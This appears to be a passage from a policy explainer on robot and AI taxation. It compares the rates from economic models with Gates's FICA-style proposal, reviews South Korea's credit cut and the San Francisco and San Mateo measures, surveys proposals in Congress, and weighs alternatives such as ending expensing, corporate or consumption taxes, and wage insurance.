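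In Beraja and Zorzi's model, slowing automation is therefore justified on efficiency grounds, even if the government has no preference for helping poorer people. It still helps when the government provides generous social insurance. The working paper version estimates that the best policy raises welfare by 4%, compared with 0.21% in the later version of Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's model. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but the gap suggests that workers' inability to borrow could matter more than wage inequality.

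This argument also supports only a temporary tax. In Beraja and Zorzi's calculations, the government can stop taxing automation after about 40 years, once displaced workers have found other jobs or retired. New workers can train for less exposed occupations.

Using a model of the US tax system, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo find a related reason to slow automation: a displaced worker may lose more than the company saves. They also find that a tax on additional automation can be better than a higher tax on all capital, which makes machines more expensive even in tasks they do far better than people. A tax aimed at tasks where machines and workers cost about the same avoids that waste. Gates's version would tax machines for every task, including many where the tax could not save a job.

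Another argument is that layoffs reduce demand for what other companies sell. Each company keeps the full saving from replacing its own workers but bears only a small part of the lost spending, so companies could together automate more than is good for any of them. Tax Research UK (2026), a blog on tax policy, quotes the abstract of a paper that makes this argument with a model of competing companies. The argument is weaker if the owners of AI spend their extra profits, if prices fall, or if the government and the central bank support demand in other ways.

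### How the optimal rates compare with FICA

The table compares these rates using Gates's example of a $10-an-hour robot that replaces a $20-an-hour worker. It counts the whole $10 as the cost of the machine. If part of the $10 paid for electricity or repairs, the robot taxes from the three models would add less to the robot's cost.

| Tax | Share of the robot's cost | Added cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
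| Thuemmel, earlier version | 0.86% to 1.8% | 9 to 18 cents |
| Costinot and Werning, published range | 1% to 3.7% | 10 to 37 cents |
| Guerreiro and colleagues, first decade | 5.15% to 7% | 52 to 70 cents |
| FICA on the robot's cost | 15.3% | $1.53 |
| FICA on the worker's wage | 30.6% | $3.06 |

Even the smaller FICA charge is more than twice the highest rate from the models. The charge on the worker's wage, which is closer to what Gates described to Klein, is about eight times the top of Costinot and Werning's published range. The models therefore support taxing robots, at least machines that replace lower-paid workers, but at lower rates than Gates proposed.

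The gap would widen as machines got cheaper. If the robot's cost fell to $5 an hour, a $3.06 charge would be about 61% of that cost, and at $2 it would be 153%. In the models by Guerreiro and colleagues and by Costinot and Werning, the best tax rate eventually falls as robots get cheaper. Under Gates's rule the rate would rise, because the charge depends on the human wage.

The United States also already taxes robots lightly, through taxes on business profits. The later version of Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's model treats a 5% effective tax rate on equipment as equal to a 1.8% tax on buying a robot, so the 3.3% effective rate under current law equals a purchase tax of about 1.2%. Congress would have to add only about four percentage points to reach the model's best purchase tax rate of 5.15%. It could do that by making companies deduct equipment more slowly, without applying payroll taxes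 to robots.

These rates may be too low for AI. Guerreiro and colleagues matched their model to three decades in which automation spread fairly slowly, and Costinot and Werning relied on evidence about industrial robots. AI could displace people faster and in more occupations at once. Beraja and Zorzi's argument would then be stronger, because more people would be looking for work and using up their savings at the same time. But they express their main result as a slower pace of automation, which doesn't imply that the right tax on a machine equals the payroll tax on a person.

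### Does lost revenue justify a robot tax?

Most of these models don't include Gates's fiscal argument. Guerreiro and colleagues consider it but reject it because automation in their model raises output and total tax revenue, so the government doesn't need to replace the taxes that routine workers used to pay.

In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) show why higher tax revenue may not be enough for public services to keep up with the economy. Suppose a country taxes labor income at 40% and capital income at 20%, and labor receives 60% of national income. Tax revenue is then 32% of national income. If automation makes the economy 12% larger but cuts labor's share to 55%, revenue falls to 31% of national income. The government collects about 8.5% more money, but public services would need 12% more to keep up.

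Using data from the 27 EU countries, Bastani and colleagues estimate that automation on this scale would increase the yearly deficit by nearly 1% of national income if public services grew as much as people wanted. If services stayed the same, the deficit would shrink by 1.5% of national income. Without new taxes, services could grow by 7.3% before the deficit started to worsen, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%.

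FICA taxes fund both services and cash benefits. Medicare pays for health care, one of the services in the model, and demand for health care tends to grow as people get richer. Social Security pays cash, and new retirees' benefits depend on average wages. If wages grow more slowly than the economy, future benefits do too, which limits the damage to the program's finances. In the model, linking cash benefits to wages or prices could offset the larger deficit entirely.

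Gates's worry about revenue is therefore more reasonable than Guerreiro and colleagues suggest, but it is a reason to raise more money, not to raise it specifically from robots. Under the production efficiency theorem, the government should raise it from households, including the owners of machines. Bastani and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding by Kleven and Zidar that automation calls for a more progressive tax on labor income.

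### When AI can do nearly all work

The argument for taxing robots to protect wages fails if automation goes far enough. In the simplest version of Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the best robot tax is positive while companies still employ routine workers and zero once robots do all the routine work. By then there are no routine wages for the tax to raise, so it would only reduce output.

The case for taxing AI also depends on the order in which it replaces different groups of workers. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy with cognitive workers, manual workers, physical capital and AI. It concludes that the government should start taxing AI when cognitive workers begin to consider switching to manual jobs. This may happen once AI can replace people across many cognitive tasks.

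This result is consistent with the robot models. As long as office workers earn more than builders, AI that competes with office workers reduces inequality. If AI lowers their pay enough to make construction work attractive, office workers become the group that needs protection. On this view, a tax on AI could be premature in 2026 but justified a few years later.

The effect of a tax also depends on who owns the technology. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) separates AI software from the computers and robots it runs on. If ownership of AI software is more concentrated than ownership of other capital, a token tax could reduce inequality more than a general capital tax in the short run. This gives Gates's August proposal some support that the robot models don't provide. But the argument is about the wealth of AI's owners, so it would apply even if AI displaced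 no workers.

Korinek and Lockwood go further and consider machines that can do virtually all economically valuable work. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), they argue that the main burden of taxation will have to move away from labor. They favor relying first on consumption taxes, which would tax AI owners when they spend their profits, without discouraging companies from using the technology.

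They also distinguish AI services that people consume from AI that businesses use to produce other things. Under that distinction, the government could tax a family's AI tutor but would leave the same model untaxed in a factory. This applies the production efficiency theorem to AI and leads to much the same business exemption that Irwin, Wu and Barez propose for their token tax.

Consumption taxes could fail later if AI systems accumulated resources for themselves and people consumed only a small part of what the economy produced. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood consider autonomous systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can match people at nearly any task. They compare taxing these systems to harvesting a natural resource. If the government takes too much now, the systems will have less to grow with, and there will be less to tax later.

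The best rate then depends on how patient people are. Suppose $1 left with these systems grows to $2 in ten years. People who discount the future at 3% a year value that $2 at about $1.49 today, so they would leave the dollar to grow. At 10% a year, the $2 is worth only 77 cents today, so they would take the dollar now.

A FICA-style charge would be an odd fit for such an economy, because there would be few human wages left to base it on.

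### Who would pay the tax?

The business that pays a robot tax to the government doesn't necessarily bear its cost. In the short run, much of the cost would fall on the owners of existing machines, because they can't undo the purchase. A tax on those machines' past gains in value could be very high without reducing the number of robots already in use. Costinot and Werning mention this possibility but leave it out of their estimates. A tax that investors expected to last would also discourage investment in new machines.

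In the long run, owners can avoid most of the tax burden by investing elsewhere until their after-tax return recovers. AI suppliers could bear more of it if a few of them made unusually high profits, because they might cut prices to keep customers. A tax on those profits would fall on the suppliers more directly.

Customers would pay the tax if competition had already brought prices close to costs. In year five of the call center example, each call sells for $3 and costs about $1.30 to handle, including a fifth of the AI system's price. A tax of 69 cents a call would cut the company's profit from $1.70 to $1.01 if it couldn't raise its price. If competition later pushed the price down close to cost, it would fall to about $1.99 instead of $1.30, and customers would pay the full 69 cents.

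Workers who have never competed with a machine would bear some of the cost of a robot tax. In the simplest version of Guerreiro and colleagues' model, robot makers have constant costs and earn no extra profit, so the tax doesn't hurt them. Routine workers gain from the tax and non-routine workers lose. For example, a tax on warehouse robots could raise the pay of packers and lower the pay of the technicians who maintain the robots.

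The size of these effects depends on how freely investment moves in and out of the country. Bastani and colleagues found that automation raises wages if investors can supply as much capital as companies want, but lowers them if the amount of capital is fixed. The more freely investment moves, the more of it a US robot tax would push abroad, and the more of the cost workers would bear instead of owners.

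One advantage of a charge on machine work done in the United States is that it would collect the same amount whoever owned the machine. Bastani and colleagues point out that profits paid to foreign owners escape a country's consumption tax, and its capital tax too if that tax applies only to residents. But foreign owners could still pass the cost of the charge on to American customers and workers.

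A robot tax high enough to save a job would raise no money from the robot, because the employer would keep the worker instead. In Gates's example, the tax would have to exceed the $11.53 an hour that the robot saves, nearly four times the larger FICA charge. The government would continue to collect ordinary FICA on the worker's wages, and the employer or its customers would give up the saving.

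## Where have governments tried to tax automation?

No country appears to charge a general tax on the work that machines do. South Korea's 2017 tax reform, which the press often calls the first robot tax, only reduced a subsidy. San Francisco taxes rides in driverless cars, but it taxes ride-hailing trips with human drivers at the same rate. A fee proposed by a California county was awaiting a final vote in September 2026. The European Parliament dropped the idea in 2017, and Congress has not enacted any of the American proposals.

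### South Korea's smaller subsidy

In 2002, South Korea introduced a tax credit for companies that buy equipment to raise productivity. Companies subtract the credit directly from their tax bill, on top of the usual deductions for depreciation. In August 2017, the new government of President Moon Jae-in announced that it would cut the credit for all but small companies. Yoon (2017), in *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'*, described the plan as a first move that might slow automation, and newspapers abroad also called it a robot tax.

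| Company size | Credit in 2017 | Credit from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 7% of the purchase price | 7% |
| Medium | 5% | 3% |
| Large | 3% | 1% |

After the cut, the government still paid part of the cost of every eligible robot. *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (Braun, 2026) gives the example of a $100,000 machine depreciated over ten years, with a 24% tax rate and a 5% discount rate. For a medium-sized company, the credit and deductions together were worth $24,459 before the reform and $22,459 afterward, so the machine's after-tax cost rose 2.6%, from about $75,500 to $77,500. The reduced benefit was still worth more than a 40% first-year deduction with no credit.

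Besides robots, the credit covered equipment such as design computers, automated warehouses, chip-making machinery and high-speed textile spinning machines. The reform was meant to reduce inequality rather than slow automation. Moon wanted to roll back tax breaks for large corporations, and his government also raised the top income tax rate and cut research credits for large firms.

### What happened to robots and jobs in South Korea

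The reform is still the best available evidence on what a small robot tax might do. It raised a machine's cost by 2.6%, which is within the 1% to 3.7% range that Costinot and Werning recommend for a robot tax and about a sixth of what a 15.3% FICA charge on that cost would add.

Braun and four colleagues compared robot installations in South Korean and Japanese industries from 2014 to 2021. They estimate that, after the reform, South Korean industries installed about 30% fewer robots per year than they would have if they had followed the Japanese pattern. They also found a fall using a second statistical method, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. Within South Korea, installations fell more in industries where more companies lost part of the credit.

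A 30% fall is a very large response to a 2.6% cost increase, though Braun cites a study in which ending a 40% first-year deduction, a tax break of similar value, reduced investment by 17% to 20%. Other changes probably contributed to the fall. South Korea raised the corporate tax rate on its most profitable companies in the same year, and the industry figures include their robots. Installations had also started to fall in 2017, even though companies had a reason to buy early that year and collect the higher credit.

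The researchers avoided some of these problems by comparing similar South Korean companies, some of which kept the full credit, and excluding the most profitable ones. They had no data on each company's robots, so they measured all investment in long-lasting assets. At companies that lost part of the credit, this investment fell by about 3% of total assets relative to companies that kept all of it. The whole decline came from smaller and younger companies, which usually find it harder to raise money.

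The effect on jobs was weaker:

| Companies that lost part of the credit | Change in investment, as a share of assets | Change in number of employees | Change in total staff costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −2.8 points | +2.0% (not significant) | −0.3% (not significant) |
| Larger and older | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.3% | +1.3% (not significant) |
| Smaller and younger | −5.5 points | +1.9% (not significant) | −0.4% (not significant) |

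Only the larger and older companies clearly hired more people. Their staff costs rose much less than their headcount, which suggests they mostly added lower-paid workers. Braun also summarizes a 2024 working paper by Kang and colleagues, who used tax records and found a similar 3.8% increase in employment at companies with revenue between 50 and 200 billion won, along with lower earnings per worker. These results are mixed for Gates's proposal. The reform may have created jobs at some companies, but payroll tax depends on total wages, and neither group of companies had a measurable increase in staff costs.

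The larger companies' sales and profits also improved. Braun and her colleagues infer that the old credit had encouraged them to buy robots that weren't worth the money. This is plausible but hard to prove, because their total investment barely changed and there is no data showing whether they bought fewer robots.

The findings can be quoted both for and against a robot tax. *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025), a shorter summary of the same research, reports that affected firms increased employment, but the full 2026 text reports no significant increase on average. ITIF (2026), which opposes robot taxes, stresses the fall in installations and the lack of an average effect on jobs. It also gives the cut for large firms as 7% to 3%, which makes the reform look twice as big as it was.

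Japan, by contrast, used a tax credit to encourage this kind of investment. *Robots on Sale* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) found that eligible companies adopted more robots. Together, the two countries' experiences make it fairly clear that companies respond to the tax treatment of robots, but they provide much less evidence about whether a tax would save jobs.

South Korea has since merged the automation credit into a general credit for business investment. People there and in the United States are again proposing actual taxes on robots and tokens. *Don't tax the robot* (2025), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, argues against them.

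### San Francisco's tax on driverless rides

In 2017, Jane Kim, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, took up Gates's idea. She proposed taxing business owners when a robot takes over a person's job, according to *Bill Gates’ Plan to Tax Robots Could Become a Reality* (Price, 2017). Kim hoped to put a measure before California's voters, but it never reached the ballot.

Her campaign came before any large loss of jobs. Doug Bloch, a political director for the Teamsters union in Northern California, told CBS News that automation had not yet caused mass layoffs among hotel, trucking or food service workers, though he expected it to. His union wanted severance pay and retraining for drivers who lost their jobs. Technology companies, including Savioke, a San Jose company that made three-foot-tall delivery robots, replied that their products would mostly assist workers.

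In 2018, California enacted a narrower law that let San Francisco tax each ride in an automated vehicle that starts in the city. Fisher Phillips' *Rise of the Robot Tax?* (2018), a law firm's commentary, called this a step toward a robot tax. The law also covered ride-hailing companies that use human drivers, and in November 2019 the city's voters approved a tax on both. The standard rate is 3.25% of the fare for a private ride and 1.5% for a shared one, and the money goes to public transit and street safety.

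On a $20 private ride, the tax is 65 cents with or without a driver. It is easy to administer because the companies already record every fare. But it taxes only the fare. A ride-hailing driver usually also owes self-employment tax, and no similar tax applies to a driverless car, so the advantage that Gates objects to remains.

### San Mateo County's fee on replacing workers

San Mateo County, just south of San Francisco, has proposed something closer to Kim's plan. Supervisor Ray Mueller got the idea from discussions about AI and jobs and from news of humanoid robots in Asia, according to *County supervisor wants to regulate humanoid robots* (Cartwright, 2026). He was also worried about lithium-ion battery fires, which require special firefighting equipment. On August 11, 2026, the county's supervisors voted unanimously for his resolution to have county staff draft an ordinance. ABC7 San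 Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026) described the resolution as one of the first of its kind in the country.

The supervisors advanced the draft by 4 votes to 0 on September 15. TechSpot's *California county wants businesses replacing workers with robots to offer equal-pay jobs* (2026) explains how it would work. A business would need a permit for any robot that runs on rechargeable lithium-ion batteries, uses cameras or sensors, and operates with some autonomy in a space that workers or the public can enter. The business would have to assess the robot's economic impact and choose one of three options for each worker it displaces:

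- move the worker to another job with at least equal pay;
- give 60 days' notice and severance pay;
- pay a "County Automation Impact Fee" into a fund for retraining.

An employer could therefore avoid the fee, and a new business that opened with robots and no staff would never owe it. The first option would protect payroll tax revenue best, since the worker would stay on a payroll.

The definition of a robot is easy to apply but leaves out most automation. A humanoid that stocks shelves would need a permit, but a robot arm that plugs into the wall would not, nor would the software that replaced the 100 agents in the call center example. The Almanac's *San Mateo County advances rules for autonomous robots* (2026) notes that the ordinance would also apply only in unincorporated areas. Businesses in Redwood City and the county's other cities would be exempt.

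Mueller told KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots* (2026) that he wanted permits to show where companies were using robots and to help pay for fighting battery fires. He doesn't present the measure as a way to slow automation. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told KQED that humanoid robots were still at least ten years from doing practical tasks well. A representative of the San Mateo Labor Council said she was already seeing trials in home cleaning, manufacturing and warehouses. In San Francisco, customers can hire a humanoid cleaner for $30 an hour, though people supervise it remotely.

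As of September 18, the county had not given final approval to the ordinance, which would take effect 30 days after adoption. The fee could face a legal challenge. California's constitution treats most local charges as taxes that need voter approval unless they fit an exception, such as covering the reasonable cost of issuing a permit. A fee that pays for retraining might not qualify, although the county could argue that the fee is voluntary because employers have two other options.

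### The European Parliament's 2017 vote

The European Parliament considered a much broader idea and rejected it in the same week that Quartz published its interview with Gates. In 2016, Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member from Luxembourg, had drafted a report on legal rules for robots. She suggested that companies might have to report how much robots and AI contributed to their results, so that governments could use the information for taxes and social security contributions. She also proposed that companies disclose how much they saved in those contributions by using robots in place of people, which is almost exactly the figure Gates's tax would require.

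On February 16, 2017, the full Parliament approved the resolution on robotics by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, but only after removing the idea of a robot tax. Delvaux blamed the center-right, liberal and conservative groups and accused them of ignoring the possible harm to jobs. The International Federation of Robotics, which represents the industry, welcomed the decision and argued that the tax would have hurt competitiveness and employment.

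Headlines overstated what the vote decided. The Parliament can't propose EU laws, and EU tax measures generally need the agreement of every member country, so keeping Delvaux's text would only have asked the European Commission to consider the matter. The final resolution still asked the Commission to monitor employment and study how automation could affect social security finances.

### Proposals in Congress and the states

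In the United States, the best-known call for a robot tax since 2017 came from Senator Bernie Sanders. In an October 2025 report, his staff on the Senate committee that handles health, education and labor proposed taxing large companies that replace workers with machines and giving the money to the workers harmed. They also recommended a 32-hour workweek without a pay cut. The report had no legal force, and Sanders was in the committee's minority.

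The report's headline claim was that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, more than six times Goldman Sachs's forecast of 15 million. The staff used ChatGPT to judge how much of each occupation machines could do, which doesn't show whether employers would find it worthwhile to replace people. Bloomberg Law's *States Consider AI-Driven Job Loss Fixes* (2025) contrasts the figure with studies that predict AI will increase the number of jobs.

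Representative Greg Casar's bill would tax tokens or AI revenue, so officials wouldn't have to show that a machine replaced anyone. New York legislators, by contrast, proposed a surcharge in 2023 on companies that displace workers with machinery, AI or other software. The surcharge would equal the state and local taxes based on those workers' wages. The New York bill is probably the closest any American bill has come to Gates's idea, but it would not have replaced federal FICA revenue, and it did not become law.

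Lawmakers have shown more interest in counting the jobs lost to automation than in taxing it. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make large companies and federal agencies report to the Department of Labor every quarter the jobs they cut and the positions they left empty because of AI. The empty positions matter because the decline in young people's employment has come mostly from reduced hiring.

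A California bill, SB 951, would require employers to give 60 days' written notice before laying off 50 or more workers within 30 days because of AI or other automation, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. State law already requires notice of certain mass layoffs, but it doesn't make employers identify the ones caused by AI. A company that automated gradually, or stopped hiring, would not have to give notice under the bill.

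These measures depend on employers to say why they are cutting jobs. In March 2025, New York added a question about automation to the form that employers file before large layoffs. Employers filed hundreds of notices in the first few months without reporting automation as a cause. Some may have had no such layoffs to report, but a tax on replacing workers with machines would give employers a much stronger reason to deny that they had done so.

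Bloomberg Law reported in October 2025 that few state bills on job losses from AI had passed a legislature and even fewer had become law. Opponents include employers and RCRC, a group representing rural counties, which objects in *Shaping AI’s effect on employment in California* (2026) to bills that would give counties new duties without state money to carry them out.

### Why governments have not gone further

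The measures that made the most progress avoid measuring a machine's work:

| Measure | What officials would count | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's credit cut | Purchases of listed equipment | In force from 2018 |
| San Francisco's ride tax | Fares, with or without a driver | In force since 2020 |
| San Mateo County's fee | Workers displaced by certain battery-powered robots | Final vote pending in September 2026 |
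| Delvaux's draft | Robots' contribution to company results | Dropped in 2017 |
| New York's surcharge | Taxes on displaced workers' wages | Not enacted |
| Casar's bill | Tokens or AI revenue | Not enacted |

South Korea and San Francisco used records that companies already kept. San Mateo County would have to create records through permits, which may be feasible for a small number of physical robots. Delvaux's draft and the New York bill would have required companies to separate the effect of machines from everything else that affects their profits and staffing. Casar's bill would be simpler to administer, so its difficulties are probably more political than technical.

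Opponents everywhere have made much the same argument, that a robot tax would discourage useful investment and send it to places without one. The risk of losing investment is greatest for a county or state, since a business can avoid the tax by moving a short distance. *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026), a column by the think tank ITIF for a South Korean newspaper, accepts that concern about tax systems built around human work is understandable but opposes new taxes on AI as the answer. Personal income taxes and social security contributions each supply roughly a quarter of tax revenue in the mostly rich democracies of the OECD.

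The lack of large job losses has also weakened the case for a robot tax. Braun and her colleagues write that such a tax might become useful if automation displaced workers on a large scale, but they see little need for one now. In 2017, Kim and Delvaux had to base their argument for a tax on layoffs that had not happened.

A government can shift part of its tax base from payrolls to companies' value added without having to define a robot. Germany and Austria have debated a levy on value added since the late 1970s without adopting one, but Italy has had a related tax since 1998. Its regions tax companies' net value added, and this tax replaced employers' health contributions, among other charges. Companies can deduct depreciation, so the tax falls less heavily on machines than the levy in the call center example. Since 2015, they have also been able to deduct the full cost of permanent employees,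 so the tax now favors permanent staff over other ways of producing the same value.

### Prospects in the Congress that meets in January 2027

A federal tax on machine work is unlikely to pass soon. Pending bills will expire when the new Congress convenes on January 3, so Casar would have to reintroduce his. President Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, could veto a new tax, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In 2025, he signed the law that made the immediate deduction for equipment permanent.

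Senate procedure would make Gates's FICA version harder to pass than a token tax. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, but a special budget process allows many tax changes to pass with a simple majority. That process excludes changes to Social Security. A robot tax paid into Social Security's trust funds would therefore probably need 60 votes, while a token tax that went to the general budget might need only 51.

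Political interest in AI is growing quickly. Fried reports that Sanders called in early December for the United States to treat AI as a national emergency, and Gates has asked the new Congress to act on his agenda within its first 100 days. But lawmakers will have to divide their time between the tax change and the letter's other requests, such as a new body to direct AI policy. Members who would never vote for a new tax could still support some of those requests.

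A reporting requirement like the one Hawley and Warner proposed seems much more likely than a tax. It has sponsors in both parties, would cost the government little and doesn't require Congress to decide whether automation is harmful. It could also help Congress design a later tax by showing which occupations are losing work to AI, although companies would probably report less openly if they expected the figures to determine their tax bills.

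## Would another tax or subsidy serve Gates's aims better?

Ordinary tax changes could achieve most of what Gates wants without a payroll tax on machines, but no single change would achieve all of it. He wants to remove the tax system's bias toward machines, replace lost revenue, slow job losses, and help the people who lose their jobs. Ending the immediate deduction for equipment would reduce the bias most, and a consumption tax is probably the most durable source of revenue. Neither would slow job losses much, so displaced workers would depend on direct payments, which any of these tax changes could fund.

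The table uses the earlier scenario in which 10% of taxable wages disappear and FICA receipts fall by $173 billion a year.

| | Tax push toward machines | Lost payroll tax | Job losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICA charge on machine work | More than removes it | Replaces it, if officials can measure the work | Slows them a little |
| Payroll tax cut | Narrows it | Costs $113 billion a year per point | Slows them a little |
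| Wage subsidy | Narrows it | Adds to the cost | Slows them if large; can help displaced workers |
| No expensing for equipment | Removes most of it | About $200 billion a year at first | Slows them a little |
| Higher corporate tax | Can strengthen it | About $14 billion a year per point | Only pays for help |
| Higher capital gains tax | Little effect | Depends on when owners sell | Only pays for help |
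| Consumption tax | Narrows it only if it replaces FICA | Over $3 trillion in ten years at 5% | Only pays for help |
| Public wealth fund | No effect | Needs about $4.3 trillion in assets | Only pays for help |

### Making workers cheaper

Congress could cut FICA taxes on workers instead of taxing robots. At 2025 receipts, each percentage point cut from the combined 15.3% rate would cost the government about $113 billion a year and save the employer of Gates's $20-an-hour worker at most 20 cents an hour. Even so, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's results imply that labor tax cuts would have cost less than about $54,000 per job, under a third of what the tax cuts for capital cost.

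A payroll tax cut takes money from the trust funds Gates wants to protect. Congress avoided this in 2011 and 2012, when it cut the worker's share by two percentage points, by reimbursing Social Security from general revenue. Doing so again would require another tax or more borrowing.

A wage subsidy can target particular jobs. *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a policy paper OpenAI published in April 2026, suggests wage-linked incentives for companies that keep and train workers, according to The Decoder. But much of the money paid to employers goes to jobs that were never at risk. If a company collects $5,000 for each of 1,000 workers, and would otherwise have laid off 50 of them, each saved job costs the government $100,000. Keeping the worker in Gates's example would take a subsidy of $11.53 an hour, or about $24,000 a year, nearly four times the FICA on that job.

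Paying displaced workers is cheaper. Under wage insurance, the government makes up part of the difference when someone moves to a lower-paid job. A federal program for older workers displaced by trade used to cover half the difference for up to two years. If a person who earned $50,000 takes a job that pays 15% less, half the loss is $3,750 a year. At that rate, covering all 208,000 people whose layoffs companies have blamed on AI would cost $780 million a year. Wage insurance wouldn't slow automation, but officials would only have to confirm that a worker lost a job and now earns less, not that a machine was responsible.

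### Ending the immediate deduction

If Congress ended expensing, companies would again deduct the price of equipment over several years. By the Tax Foundation's figure, spreading the deduction over six years reduces its value by 18%, so a robot would have to earn about 4.8% more before tax to break even. For Gates's $10-an-hour robot, that is about 48 cents an hour, most of the 65 cents needed to raise the tax on its return to the rate on labor.

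Batchelder estimates that expensing costs about $2 trillion over ten years, an average of $200 billion a year, which is more than the $173 billion loss. But ending expensing would raise that money mostly in the early years. Companies would still deduct the full price eventually, and revenue would fall as the delayed deductions built up.

Ending expensing only for automation equipment would bring back the problem of defining automation. Ending it for all equipment would avoid that problem but would also make tractors and hospital scanners more expensive. Either way, a company that rents AI would pay more only if its supplier passed on the cost of losing the write-off on chips and data centers.

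Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, recommends a broader version of this change. In his August 2026 reply to Gates, published by GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, he proposed equalizing the tax treatment of labor and capital. He would spend the proceeds on retraining and on topping up the pay of workers who land in lower-paying jobs, and he thinks Congress could do it in its next session. He also supports a robot tax, for the same reason as Gates, but would drop the token tax.

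Etzioni compares taxing tokens to taxing keystrokes. A high school class that works through calculus with an AI tutor uses tokens continuously, while a model that replaces a 40-person customer service center might use relatively few. The tax could therefore fall hardest on the educational uses that Gates wants to spare. This is a serious objection because changing the rate would not make token use track job losses.

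His argument about revenue is less convincing. He cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of AI at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to seven cents in October 2024. But most customers move to newer, more expensive models, and they use more tokens as prices fall. A percentage tax could therefore bring in more money each year even while the price of any given ability drops sharply.

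He also warns that people can run models on laptops and phones, or on servers in countries that don't sign up to the tax. He adds that a tax on American services would make Chinese models look cheaper. Taxing imported AI services would address only his concern about foreign suppliers.

Etzioni's plan to tax labor and capital equally would have to cover software and computing equipment as well as physical robots, because the customer service center in his example runs on software. Congress would also have to equalize the rates by raising taxes on capital, since cutting taxes on labor would raise no money for retraining.

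### Taxing profits and fortunes

A higher corporate tax wouldn't necessarily discourage automation and could even encourage it. When companies can deduct the full cost of an investment immediately, the tax falls mostly on rents, which are returns above the minimum investors need to go ahead. Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing rents, including monopoly profits in AI, because an investment with unusually high profits is still worth making after the tax. They see the corporate tax as one way to do this, as long as deductions leave the minimum return untaxed.

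A higher corporate tax rate can strengthen the tax incentive to buy machines when companies borrow. In the earlier example of a machine bought with borrowed money, the deductions turned a $500 loss into a gain of about $600. If Congress raised the corporate rate from 21% to 28% and changed nothing else, the gain would rise to about $850, because each deduction would be worth more. A higher rate would weaken the incentive only if Congress also limited expensing or the deduction for interest.

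The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2024 that raising the corporate tax rate by one percentage point would bring in roughly $14 billion a year. Replacing $173 billion would therefore take an increase of about 12 points, to around 33%, and probably more once companies responded by moving profits abroad.

Higher capital gains taxes would reach the people who own AI companies. The richest 1% of Americans own more than half of the nation's stock market wealth, according to *Bill Gates believes a billionaire's tax is the only option* (Pringle, 2026). Gates told the Financial Times that tax systems in a world of AI would have to include "the ability to tax billionaires", and that philanthropy is voluntary and can't be the safety net (Pringle, 2026).

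A capital gains tax is due only when an owner sells, and heirs generally owe nothing on gains from before the owner's death. A higher rate gives founders another reason to keep their shares. A yearly wealth tax would avoid that delay but cause others, because officials would have to value private companies and opponents would challenge a federal version in court. According to Pringle, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and former chief executive Eric Schmidt have moved to tax-friendly states amid California's proposal for a billionaire tax. People couldn't avoid a federal tax by moving to another state.

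### Could competition leave too little profit to tax?

One argument for taxing AI use instead of profit is that competition may leave AI companies with thin profits. Gates doesn't make that argument in *Guest essay*, an abridged version of his August essay. In 2017 he was open to taxing profits. ITPro's *Robot workers should pay their fair share in tax, says Bill Gates* quotes him as saying that some of the money could come from the profits that labor-saving efficiency generates.

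The argument is partly right. An AI company with $1 billion in revenue would owe $30 million under a 3% revenue tax, whatever its costs. A 21% corporate tax would raise as much only if profit were at least a seventh of revenue, and would raise nothing if the company broke even. Korinek and Lockwood describe a more extreme case, in which AI systems run companies by themselves and reinvest most of the surplus, leaving little taxable profit.

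But even when the AI company's profits are thin, corporate tax still applies to the savings that have moved to its customers. In year five of the call center example, a 15.3% token tax raises only $15,300, while the call center makes about $1.7 million in profit. It owes about $357,000 in corporate tax on that profit, up from about $146,000 when it employed 100 agents.

If competition then reached the call centers too, prices would fall and the people who use them would get the saving. Neither a profit tax nor a percentage tax on tokens would raise much. A consumption tax would raise more, because people would spend most of what they saved on something else. Thin profits are therefore a better argument for a consumption tax than for a token tax.

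Taxable profits are also sometimes low for reasons unrelated to competition. An AI company that writes off the full cost of a new data center immediately may report little taxable income in a year when its business is doing well. Congress could change that by ending immediate write-offs.

Representative Greg Casar gives another reason to prefer a token tax. In the DealBook interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, he said that corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI, whereas AI use would grow as unemployment grew. His tax would start low and rise if AI caused significant job losses, and the money would pay for new jobs through a Work Protection Administration. A low starting rate makes sense while job losses are small. But officials would have to decide how much unemployment AI had caused, and if they overestimated it, the tax could rise in an ordinary recession.

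### Which taxes still work when wages shrink?

About three quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labor, by Korinek and Lockwood's account. Their working paper asks what a government can tax as that share of the economy shrinks. Korinek and Lockwood start with the most that taxes on labor could ever raise:

maximum labor tax revenue ÷ output = s ÷ (1 + e × s)

Here s is labor's share of output, and e measures how strongly people's work responds to the pay they keep. Suppose e is 0.5. With labor's share at 56%, a labor tax could raise at most about 44% of output, at a tax rate of 78%. If labor's share fell to 20%, it could raise at most about 18%. Federal, state and local governments in the United States now collect about 25% of output in taxes, so even the highest-yielding labor tax could no longer pay for public spending that kept pace with the economy.

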